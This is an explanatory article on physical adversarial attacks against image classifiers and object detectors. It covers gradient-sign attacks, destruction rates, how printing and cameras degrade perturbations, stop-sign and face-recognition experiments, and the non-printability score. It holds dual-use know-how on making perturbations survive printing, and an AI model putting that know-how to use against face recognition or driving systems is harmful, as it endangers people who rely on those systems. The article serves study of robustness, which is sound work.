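# How printing, projection and cameras distort physical adversarial attacks

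## What happens between computing a perturbation and the camera seeing it?

A physical adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-vision system give a wrong answer by changing something in front of its camera, for instance with a sticker on a road sign, a pattern on glasses frames, or light from a projector. Physical attacks grew out of digital experiments, which from 2014 onwards showed that very small changes to the numbers in an image file, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier name the wrong object. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed images altered in this way, photographed them with a phone, and gave the photos to a classifier. Physical attacks start from the same mathematics as digital ones.

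### Images, losses and norm bounds

An image file is an array of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour picture. In the usual format, each number is an integer from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. It returns a probability for each class in its list, such as "washer", and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

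During training, engineers adjust a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. It is zero when the model assigns that class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to choose the direction of the change. This gradient is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding pixel value increases.

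An adversarial perturbation d is a change to an image x, computed so that the model gets x + d wrong. The change must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could swap the image for another. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read ballot papers, states the standard problem as maximising the loss L(x + d, y) for the true class y, subject to ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε. In this inequality, called the norm bound, ‖d‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation under a chosen measure, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

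Four measures are common. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary Euclidean distance), and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. Take an image of four grey pixels with the values 100, 120, 140 and 160, and three ways of perturbing it:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
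|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, +60, 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An L-infinity bound of 2 allows only the second change, which alters every pixel slightly. An L0 bound of 1 allows only the third, which alters one of the four pixels beyond recognition and leaves the rest alone. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the L-infinity bound as a limit on the change to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. These measures only roughly approximate what a person would notice, and the paper leaves the search for a better one to later work. Optimisation tends to produce fractional pixel values, but image files store integers, so *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues that distance should be measured between the integer images. Kurakin and colleagues kept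 ε at 16 or below, out of 255, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

### Gradient-sign attacks and what they require

Close to x, the loss is almost linear, so it rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It sets d = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where J is the loss. The iterative attack, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method, takes many small steps of the same kind and after each one clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 255.

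In the four-pixel image, gradients with the signs +, −, +, − and an ε of 2 would give the second row of the table. The effects of these small changes on the loss add up across pixels. The total is small for four pixels, but with a quarter of a million, a change too faint to see may still move the loss a long way.

Both attacks, as described, are untargeted, so any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong class and takes steps that lower the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each image, to avoid trivial successes such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Other targeted attacks replace the hard bound with a penalty. They minimise the loss for the chosen class plus a constant times ‖d‖ₚ, so a larger perturbation is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than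 it increases the penalty.

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attack computed with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, and often computes the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the model's structure but not its parameters. Kamal and colleagues defend the white-box assumption for elections, arguing that the United States standard for voting equipment forbids manufacturers to keep their specifications proprietary. The assumption is much harder to defend for commercial face recognition.

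### From the file to the object and back

In a digital attack the attacker passes the array x + d straight to the target model f, and the output is y = f(x + d). A physical attacker has no such access. The array has to become an object or a patch of light, and a camera has to turn that back into an array before the model receives anything. Write P for the digital-to-physical transformation, meaning everything that changes the perturbation when someone prints, fabricates, projects or displays it. Write C for the physical-to-digital transformation, meaning everything that changes it between the scene and the numbers the model receives. The chain is then

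y = f(C(P(x + d))).

The attack works if y is wrong or, for a targeted attack, if y is the class the attacker chose. A digital attack has no P or C.

Kurakin and colleagues' experiment shows the chain in its simplest form. They carried out the first stage, generation, entirely on a computer. They computed x + d for Inception v3, laid out several clean and adversarial images on a page, and saved the page in a lossless format. At this stage, a white-box attacker controls the image, the loss, the bound and the number of steps, and can run f on the file to confirm that the perturbation works before printing it.

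The second stage is fabrication. Kurakin and colleagues printed the pages on an ordinary office printer at 600 dots per inch, with the default setting that scales each page to fit the sheet. An attacker can choose the machine and the material but has to accept how they change the pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in a survey also called *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that a high-resolution printer keeps more of the fine detail and that smooth art paper may hold a pattern better than rougher paper. With a projector, P also includes the surface that receives the light.

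The attacker can measure much of this. *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, printed a board of reference colours, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to predict how each digital colour would come out. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) used a transparent display through which the camera views the scene, and fitted a similar mapping to pairs of digital patterns and their displayed versions. Both calibrations use a camera to record the result, so they measure P together with some version of C.

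In the third stage, recapture, Kurakin and colleagues photographed the printouts with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the sheet to correct the perspective, and cropped and resized each picture to match the original. C covers all of these steps, and its output is the recaptured image. The researchers deliberately left angle, distance and lighting loosely controlled because the resulting variation might destroy perturbations that depend on "subtle, fine co-adaptation of exact pixel values". In the gradient-sign attack, for example, many tiny contributions to the loss add up only while each pixel's change keeps its sign, but blurring or a slight misalignment mixes neighbouring pixels whose changes may point in opposite directions.

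The attacker mostly has to guess what happens at this stage. White-box knowledge covers f, but an attacker with every parameter of the target model may still know nothing about the camera that feeds it, where that camera will be, or how the scene will be lit. A diagram of the chain in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) marks the path through the devices as outside the attacker's control. That is about right for the camera but a little too strong for the printer, which the attacker usually owns. A few attacks interfere with the camera itself. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) includes transparent films in front of the lens among physical attacks.

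Some of the variation in C is uncontrollable, even in a laboratory. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used three cameras to photograph a static scene at thirty-second intervals. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, and the largest difference averaged about 75 out of 255. An attacker can measure the spread of this noise but cannot predict the noise in the next frame.

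The same experimenters compared three digital patches with photographs of their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed. They attribute this to printing, but the printed patches had also passed through a camera. Because frames of an unchanged scene already differ in most pixels, a count of changed pixels cannot separate the printer's effect from the camera's. The size of the changes is better evidence. The largest difference between file and photograph averaged 221, about three times the figure for the unchanged scene and well beyond frame-to-frame noise. This comparison cannot show whether the ink, the lighting or the camera's rendering of colour caused the larger difference.

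Biton and colleagues also tried to avoid the guesswork. They project a pattern onto the object, photograph the scene, update the pattern from the result and repeat, so every step of the optimisation uses the real P and the real C. But the attacker needs a line of sight to a stationary object with a surface suitable for projection, and the camera used in the optimisation is the attacker's own.

The formula f(C(P(x + d))) applies when the attacker prints the whole image. With a sticker on a real stop sign, only the perturbation goes through P, because the sign is already a physical object. Wang, Liu and colleagues write this case as x + R(M(d), c), where M is manufacturing, R is what they call re-sampling, and c is one of an unlimited number of possible states of the environment. Their formula keeps x outside R, as though the camera recorded the sticker and the sign separately. A newer formulation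 in *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, is closer to what a camera does. It first renders the patch onto the image of the palm, then applies a random capture model to the two together.

### Two kinds of robustness

In their review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) write that a perturbation must withstand two transformations, from digital to physical and from physical back to digital. They treat the first mainly as a problem of colour, because an attack may become unstable when the printed colours differ from the computed ones. The usual remedy is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To withstand the second, the object must still deceive the model despite camera distortion or, for other sensors, spectral interference and incomplete lidar and radar echoes. The usual remedy is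 Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the perturbation for its average effect over many simulated distortions. According to Yan and Yin, most white-box physical attacks combine the two remedies.

The pairing is less neat in practice. An attacker who averages over distortions can include printing errors as well as camera effects. Jan and colleagues object that researchers had until then used the method to simulate rotations, scaling and changes of light, but had ignored what the printer and the camera themselves do to an image.

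### One path, several vocabularies

Authors divide and name this path differently. Jan and colleagues use "digital-to-physical transformation" for the entire route from the original file through printer and camera to the new file, which is P and C together, though in one passage they call it "physical-to-digital". Their "physical image" is the recaptured image, a photograph of the printout. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also uses "transfer" broadly, to cover printing, placement and recapture. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) use "digital-to-physical" only for turning digital data into a physical object, which is P alone.

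Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a "virtual-real-virtual" process. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, use nearly the same phrase and contrast it with the "virtual-to-virtual" path of a digital attack. Yan and Yin count three steps, but Wei, Tang and colleagues count four: crafting the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, gives the same count. The extra step is the model's processing of the recaptured image, written as f in the formula, so both counts describe the same events.

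The broad and narrow senses of "digital-to-physical" matter when a paper reports a loss under that name. That loss nearly always includes the effect of the camera or scanner, because a printed image must be digitized before a classifier can process it.

### The same attack with and without the chain

Kamal and colleagues compared both versions, which makes their study a useful check on how far a norm bound retains its meaning outside the computer. Their inputs were 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images of ballot bubbles. They attacked four models under L-infinity, L2, L1 and three variants of L0, then printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images. For the main comparison, they set each bound at a level that a panel of six election-security experts judged imperceptible.

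Against VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the digital L-infinity and L2 attacks left no image correctly classified, while the L1 attack left half. After printing and scanning, L1 was the most effective attack. The model correctly classified 70.8% of the L1 images, compared with 94.6% of the L2 images and all of the L-infinity images. L1 was also the most effective printed attack against two of the other three models, but its lead against one of them, ResNet-20, means little because that model still classified 97.1% of the L1 images correctly. So a ranking of attacks under f(x + d) may not hold under f(C(P(x + d))), even when the model and the bounds stay the same. C was also unusual in this experiment, because Kamal and colleagues passed every scan through a denoising network before classification to improve accuracy on clean ballots. This step may remove part of a perturbation along with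 the printing noise.

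## How much of a digital perturbation survives being printed and photographed?

Two early experiments reached conflicting conclusions. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. A year later, a group at the University of Illinois printed adversarial stop signs, photographed them from two distances, and concluded that the signs posed little threat to self-driving cars. Both groups reported their results as a destruction rate.

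### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know how often a transformation undoes an attack that had worked on the file. For each image k, let aₖ be 1 if the model classifies the clean file correctly, bₖ be 1 if it misclassifies the adversarial file, and rₖ be 1 if it classifies the adversarial image correctly after the transformation. Each is 0 otherwise. The destruction rate is then

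D = Σ aₖbₖrₖ / Σ aₖbₖ.

The denominator is the number of successful digital attacks, and the numerator is the number of those that the transformation undoes. The transformation can be a blur applied in software or the full process of printing and photographing the image, C(P(·)).

Suppose an attacker starts with 102 images and the model classifies 80 of the clean files correctly. The adversarial versions of 40 of those fool it. After those 40 adversarial images are printed and photographed, the model classifies 5 of them correctly, so D is 5/40, or 12.5%. D excludes the 22 images that the model got wrong from the start and the 40 on which the digital attack failed.

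The other 35 images are not all evidence of a robust perturbation, because a poor photograph can make the model misclassify a clean image too. Accuracy on photographs of clean images is therefore a necessary baseline. The rate is also a poor measure of targeted attacks, because it counts an image as a survivor even if the model assigns it to a class that is neither the true one nor the attacker's. Jan and colleagues measured how often a basic targeted attack still produced the chosen class, and found that its success rate fell from 100% to about zero.

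### Printed images and a phone camera

Kurakin and colleagues tested the one-step attack, the basic iterative attack and the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. For each combination of attack and ε, they picked 102 images at random, printed clean and adversarial versions, and photographed them with the phone. If the cropping software could not find all four corner codes, they discarded the whole photograph. They usually lost 3% to 6% of the images this way, and never more than 10%. They did not try to help the perturbations survive, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

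They then repeated the experiment using only images where the model classified the clean file correctly and misclassified the adversarial file with high confidence. The destruction rates below use the model's most probable answer.

| Attack | ε | Random images | Preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| One-step | 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
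| Basic iterative | 8 | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 8 | 86.3% | 88.9% |

With random images and an ε of 16, printing and photographing undid one in eight of the one-step attack's successes and nearly three-quarters of the least-likely-class attack's. Each rate is based on fewer than a hundred images, and the one-step rates on far fewer, because that attack fails on many of the digital files before they are printed. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap of 60 percentage points between these two attacks is unlikely to be due to chance.

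The order of the attacks also reversed after printing and photographing. On the digital files, the model correctly classified 79.4% of the clean images but only 1.0% of those altered by the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16. On the photographs, the figures were 71.1% and 60.0%, so the gap shrank from 78 points to 11. The one-step attack is much weaker digitally and only halves the model's accuracy at small values of ε. But about two-thirds of its photographed images at ε = 16 still fooled the model, making it the most damaging of the three attacks after printing and photographing.

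These numbers come from one printer, one phone and one model. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later test with a colour laser printer, in which printing destroyed ordinary one-step and iterative perturbations with bounds of up to 16. Whether an attack survives printing also depends on the model. In the ballot test by Kamal and colleagues, the L-infinity attack stopped working on VGG-16 after printing but still fooled CaiT on nearly half the images, almost as often as before printing.

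### Why the subtler perturbations were more fragile

The one-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full ε. The iterative attacks, which take twenty steps of size 1 at ε = 16, may raise a pixel's value and later lower it, so the pixel may finish well inside the limit. This produces a finer pattern, fitted more closely to how the particular model responds to that image. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such subtle patterns are more likely to be lost in a photograph.

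The experiment does not fully separate a perturbation's subtlety from its size. An iterative perturbation may change the image less overall than another perturbation with the same ε, even though both have the same maximum change per pixel. Size matters, since every destruction rate in the table is higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

The preselected images are better evidence for the role of subtlety. Selecting for confident digital successes lowered the one-step attack's destruction rate at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%, as one would expect if those successes had some margin to lose, but it raised the rate for both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this increase. They inferred that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through finely co-adapted pixel values, which they had suspected a photograph might destroy. If so, selecting for confidence would select the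 most delicate perturbations.

The preselected images may also have been easier to recognise. In the iterative experiments, the model correctly classified 89% to 96% of their clean photographs, compared with 71% to 77% for random images. Part of that difference arises because preselection removes images that the model misclassifies even as clean files, which the destruction rate excludes anyway. The rest could explain some of the rise, but not the fall in the one-step rates.

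*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a companion paper by the same three researchers, found the same ordering when the model changed instead of the image. They computed perturbations at ε = 16 on one network and tested the successful ones on networks with different starting weights or a different design. Between 47% and 59% of the one-step examples also fooled the second network, compared with 30% to 46% of the basic iterative ones and 9% to 15% of the least-likely-class ones. Iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of the network they were computed on, though the researchers did not pursue this explanation.

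*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) attributes both failures to the same cause. It argues that small perturbations mostly manipulate "non-robust" features, which help a model predict the class but vary from model to model and do not withstand disturbance. As an example, the paper maps which parts of a picture of a black swan a classifier relied on. The classifier relied on the texture of the feathers in the clean file, but on the neck, head and beak once random noise was added. Photographs taken from several distances and angles gave much the same result as the noise. If physical viewing makes a model rely less on fine texture, a perturbation hidden in that texture loses its influence. A few such maps can only illustrate this explanation, but it fits the 2016 figures.

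### Which distortions do the damage

A photograph of a printout combines many distortions. To examine them one at a time, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images at ε = 16 and applied each distortion in software.

Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful one-step and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the successful least-likely-class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% to 90% of the successful iterative attacks. No distortion undid every attack, and the one-step perturbations were again the most robust.

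These perturbations depend on the relations between nearby pixels, which would explain why they survive changes of brightness and contrast better than blur, JPEG compression or noise. A change of brightness adds about the same amount to every pixel, and a change of contrast multiplies every difference by about the same factor, so a pixel that the attacker made lighter than its neighbour stays lighter. Blur averages neighbouring pixels together, JPEG compression removes fine detail within small blocks, and noise adds a different random amount to each pixel, so all three disturb those relations. However, the tests covered only uniform changes of brightness and contrast, and a real printer may shift some colours much more than others.

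How much of an attack JPEG compression reverses depends on the size of the perturbation. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied the one-step attack to the ImageNet validation images at ε = 1, 5 and 10. On clean images, the OverFeat network gave its preferred class an average probability of about 0.6. At ε = 1 the attack lowered that class's average probability to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. At ε = 5 and 10 compression made almost no difference.

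Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether random noise of the same size would work as well as JPEG compression. They took the changes that compression had made to each image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels, and added them to the adversarial image. The probability of the original class fell slightly instead of recovering. So JPEG reverses a faint perturbation because of where and how it alters the image, not just how much. They did not claim to know why.

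None of these tests moved the image. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) did so in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They printed and scanned an image to see how scanning changed it, then imitated the effects in software on 10,000 one-step adversarial digits, all of which had fooled the model beforehand. Random noise restored the right answer for 28% of them, a slight blur for 59%, and a one-pixel shift for 65%. Cropping one pixel from the height and width and stretching the image back to size restored 78%, so small alignment errors undid the attack at least as often as blur did.

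These digits were easy to restore because the attack had raised ε only until the model first made a mistake, which left each image barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A one-pixel shift is also large in such a small image. Graese and colleagues then converted the digits to pure black and white, a common step in reading text, and this restored 99% of them. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". The conversion works so well because clean digits, unlike colour photographs, are already almost pure black and white, so it removes nearly all of the perturbation and very little of the digit.

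### Stop signs at two distances

Kurakin's phone pointed roughly straight at the page, but a camera on a moving car captures a sign from changing distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested whether perturbations would still work under those changes. Its main target was YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them.

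They photographed real stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign, and computed three perturbations of each, using a one-step method, an iterative method and L-BFGS optimisation. To make the one-step attack more likely to succeed, they set ε to 51, more than three times Kurakin's largest value. As a check, they perturbed 30 more signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier. They printed everything on A4 paper and photographed it with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres. They then ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of the signs perturbed to fool the classifier.

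| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (100 signs) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| One-step, against detector | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative, against detector | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, against detector | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Clean (30 signs) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| One-step, against classifier | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
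| Iterative, against classifier | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS, against classifier | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector supports their argument most clearly. At 0.5 m, it cut detection from 65% to 29%, with a destruction rate of 32%. At 1.5 m, the destruction rate was 86%, and YOLO detected the adversarial signs almost as often as the clean ones. Lu and colleagues explain that a camera with a fixed resolution cannot record such a fine-grained pattern from farther away.

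But YOLO also had trouble with clean signs at 1.5 m, which makes the rise harder to interpret. The percentages fit 21 restored signs out of 65 at 0.5 m and 24 out of 28 at 1.5 m. The denominator therefore seems to be the number of clean printed signs that YOLO detected at each distance, whereas Kurakin's formula counts clean files. YOLO detected almost as many iterative adversarial signs at 1.5 m (27) as at 0.5 m (29), but far fewer clean signs. The 28 clean signs it still detected were presumably the easiest to detect, and the perturbation may have failed on those same signs at 0.5 m too. Without results for each sign at both distances, one cannot tell how much of the rise came from distance weakening the perturbation and how much from the loss of signs on which the perturbation had worked.

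For the one-step attack on the classifier, the destruction rate instead fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back. YOLO detected only 7% of these signs at 1.5 m, against 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern, which shows up better from a distance. The samples are tiny, since the 70% and 22% rates fit 14 signs out of 20 and 2 out of 9. Still, the result led them to claim that a perturbation works best at some particular distance, which is more careful than claiming that distance destroys perturbations.

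They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO's results on the adversarial signs were much like those on the clean ones. It classified one adversarial sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest, which the researchers attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. Angle may also matter, since in the laboratory, from about 20 cm, YOLO consistently classified one perturbed sign as a toilet from a single angle and correctly from all others.

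### "No need to worry"

Lu and colleagues argued from these results that existing attacks work only in carefully chosen situations. A car approaching a sign collects many frames, so even if a perturbation succeeds at one distance, a running majority vote over the frames should still detect the sign. They expected most early frames to favor detection, because attacks are weaker from afar. But their own coarse pattern was an exception, as it was strongest at the longer distance.

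They also acknowledged that their attack was weak. It pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates and scores for unrelated objects, so many of the changes it made did nothing to hide a stop sign. Their evidence therefore concerned the attacks of the day, and they left a broader question open: "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

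Others read the same table differently. Ian Goodfellow, one of Kurakin's co-authors, told Quartz that the examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector (*Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, 2017), which is a fair description of a drop from 65% to 29%. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois group, said the correct conclusion was that more research was needed. Within days, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) confirmed how brittle an ordinary perturbation can be. Enlarging an adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the right answer. On a picture 299 pixels wide, that moves the edges by about a third of a pixel. The same post presented images that withstood such changes because the optimisation had taken them into account.

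One team made posters and stickers that caused classifiers to misread real stop signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that team's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. The classifiers had received images cropped closely to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels the sign.

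In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (December 2017) optimised patterns over frames from many videos at once, printed three of them as full-sized signs, and filmed them from a moving car. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary sign nearby. It detected the two milder ones about as often as the ordinary sign. A tiny perturbation could hide a stop sign in a single digital image, but after the resolution was halved and restored, the detector found all ten of the signs they tested. The patterns optimised over many views mostly survived the same treatment. They hypothesise that a tiny perturbation depends on many small numerical effects adding up, which almost any change upsets, and that a conspicuous one works because the network recognises it as a pattern.

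## What does printing change?

Printing can introduce errors much larger than a faint perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered photographs of faces and fooled a face-recognition network in every digital attempt. The changes averaged 1.7 out of 255 per pixel on the face. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than thirteen times as large. The error also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.2.

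Printers shift some colours much more than others, so an error of that size matters more than it would if every pixel shifted equally. In Kurakin and colleagues' software tests, uniform changes of brightness undid few attacks. An attacker can measure a repeatable shift once and allow for it, but can only prepare for the likely range of a random shift.

### From pixel values to ink

A screen makes colours by adding red, green and blue light. A printer puts cyan, magenta, yellow and black inks on white paper, and each ink absorbs part of the light. The printer's software therefore converts every pixel value into amounts of ink, usually with a table made for that printer and paper. The same file and settings give the same amounts, but switching from "document" to "photo" mode may select a different table. The conversion doesn't change the shapes in a pattern, but it may increase or reduce a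 difference of a few levels between neighbouring pixels, depending on their colours.

Some screen colours lie outside the printer's gamut, the set of colours it can reproduce, so the software has to substitute others. It may clip, moving each unprintable colour to the edge of the gamut. Two different bright greens can then become the same printed green, erasing any detail that depended on the difference. It may instead compress the whole range of colours, which preserves some of the difference between colours but lowers the contrast. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) warns that lower contrast can remove some local detail from a printed image, and recommends patches whose colours change gradually. Both methods give repeatable results, but nobody can reverse clipping from the print alone, because the two greens are now identical.

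Printing also changes tone. Ink spreads, so an area meant to be half covered usually looks darker than intended. Printer software applies a tone curve to compensate, but any remaining error exaggerates tonal differences in some parts of the range and flattens them in others. A faint pattern may survive in the midtones and vanish in deep shadow. Lighter input values still normally print lighter, so an attacker can measure the printer's tonal response and invert it wherever it is not flat. That response stays much the same until someone changes the ink or paper, or the printer drifts.

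Most printers cannot vary the strength of an ink continuously, so they create intermediate tones by placing dots and leaving gaps, sometimes with a few dot sizes. This is called halftoning. In ordered dithering, the software compares each pixel with a repeating grid of thresholds. In error diffusion, it rounds each pixel to "dot" or "no dot" and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With one dot size, a block of 8 by 8 dots can show 65 levels of an ink, about 4 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If each image pixel is printed as one such block, a change of 2 to a single pixel may disappear or come out twice as large. Error diffusion preserves such changes better on average over an area, but not at each pixel. The software usually produces the same dot pattern for the same file at the same size, but slight rescaling rearranges the pattern, and the exact size and position of each printed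 dot vary randomly.

A printer's resolution limits how many dots it can fit into each pixel of a pattern. *DOEPatch* (2023), a study of patches worn on T-shirts, enlarged a 300-pixel-wide pattern to 30 cm, so each pixel was a millimetre wide. A printer with 600 dots per inch would fit more than 500 dots into each pixel. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) used a forehead sticker 900 pixels and 13 cm wide. At the same resolution, each of its pixels would hold about a dozen dots, enough for only about a dozen levels of each ink. Halftoning therefore matters much more for a small, finely drawn perturbation than for a large patch.

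The printed material affects both colour and sharpness. Ink soaks into plain paper and spreads, which blurs fine detail and dulls colours. Coated paper and vinyl keep dots sharper, but a glossy surface can reflect a lamp and hide the pattern under a highlight. Fabric adds the texture of its threads. The average colour shift is repeatable on a given material but differs between materials, so a colour measurement on paper may be wrong for cloth. The effects of the fibres under each dot and of small differences between sheets are not repeatable.

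Colour 3D printing changes colour and detail in ways that depend on the machine. Some machines build an object from tiny drops of coloured, slightly translucent resin, so light spreads beneath the surface and mixes neighbouring colours. Others put coloured binder into white powder, which tends to give muted colours and a grainy surface. Printers that melt plastic filament usually offer only a few colours, and their nozzle width limits the detail. On all of these machines, the result can depend on which way a surface faced during printing, so a colour chart printed flat may not predict the colours on an object's sides. Much of this shift is repeatable for a given machine, material and orientation, but sanding, varnish and irregular layers add variation.

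### Penalising colours that will not print

Sharif and colleagues designed patterns for eyeglass frames, which they printed on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer. For these frames they introduced the non-printability score, or NPS. For a pixel of colour p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, taken over every p in P.

Each colour consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, and |p̂ − p| is the distance between a pixel's colour p̂ and a printable colour p. A pixel's score is the product of its distances to the printable colours, so it is zero if the pixel exactly matches one of them. The score for the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores.

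Suppose P contains only a muted red (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and an off-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Pure red (1, 0, 0) is 0.346 from the muted red and 1.277 from the off-white, so its score is 0.346 × 1.277 = 0.442. Moving halfway to the muted red, to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), lowers the score to 0.196. The optimisation minimises a weighted sum of this score, the attack loss and total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A pixel therefore keeps an unprintable colour only if that colour helps the attack enough to outweigh its higher score.

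Because the score is a product of distances, adding a mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to P lowers the score of pure red to 0.383, although grey ink does not make red any more printable. Scores computed with different palettes are therefore not comparable. Later work often uses a simpler distance. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages the distance between each pixel and a printable colour. If that colour is the nearest one, pure red scores 0.346 with or without the grey.

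A more serious weakness is that the palette is often a generic list rather than a measurement of the printer being used. Sharif and colleagues measured their palette by printing a chart that covered a fifth of the RGB colour space at even spacing and photographing it. They then reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30 to save computation. The score is still in common use, and *AdvScene* (2026) lists it among the standard terms for physical patches. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as pulling a pattern towards "predefined printable colors". A low score against another printer's list does not show that one's own printer can make the colours. *DOEPatch* avoided this problem by repeating the measurement with its own printer and phone. Even with a measured palette of 30 colours, the score penalises many printable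 colours that fall between the entries.

It is hard to tell how much the penalty helps. Sharif and colleagues' printed frames let three wearers evade recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, but the frames were also smoothed and optimised over many photographs of each wearer. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign above the threshold of 0.5, which the paper attributes to the penalty leaving too few colours. That is possible, but the result alone does not prove it, since a patch optimised without the penalty would have lost colours in printing instead.

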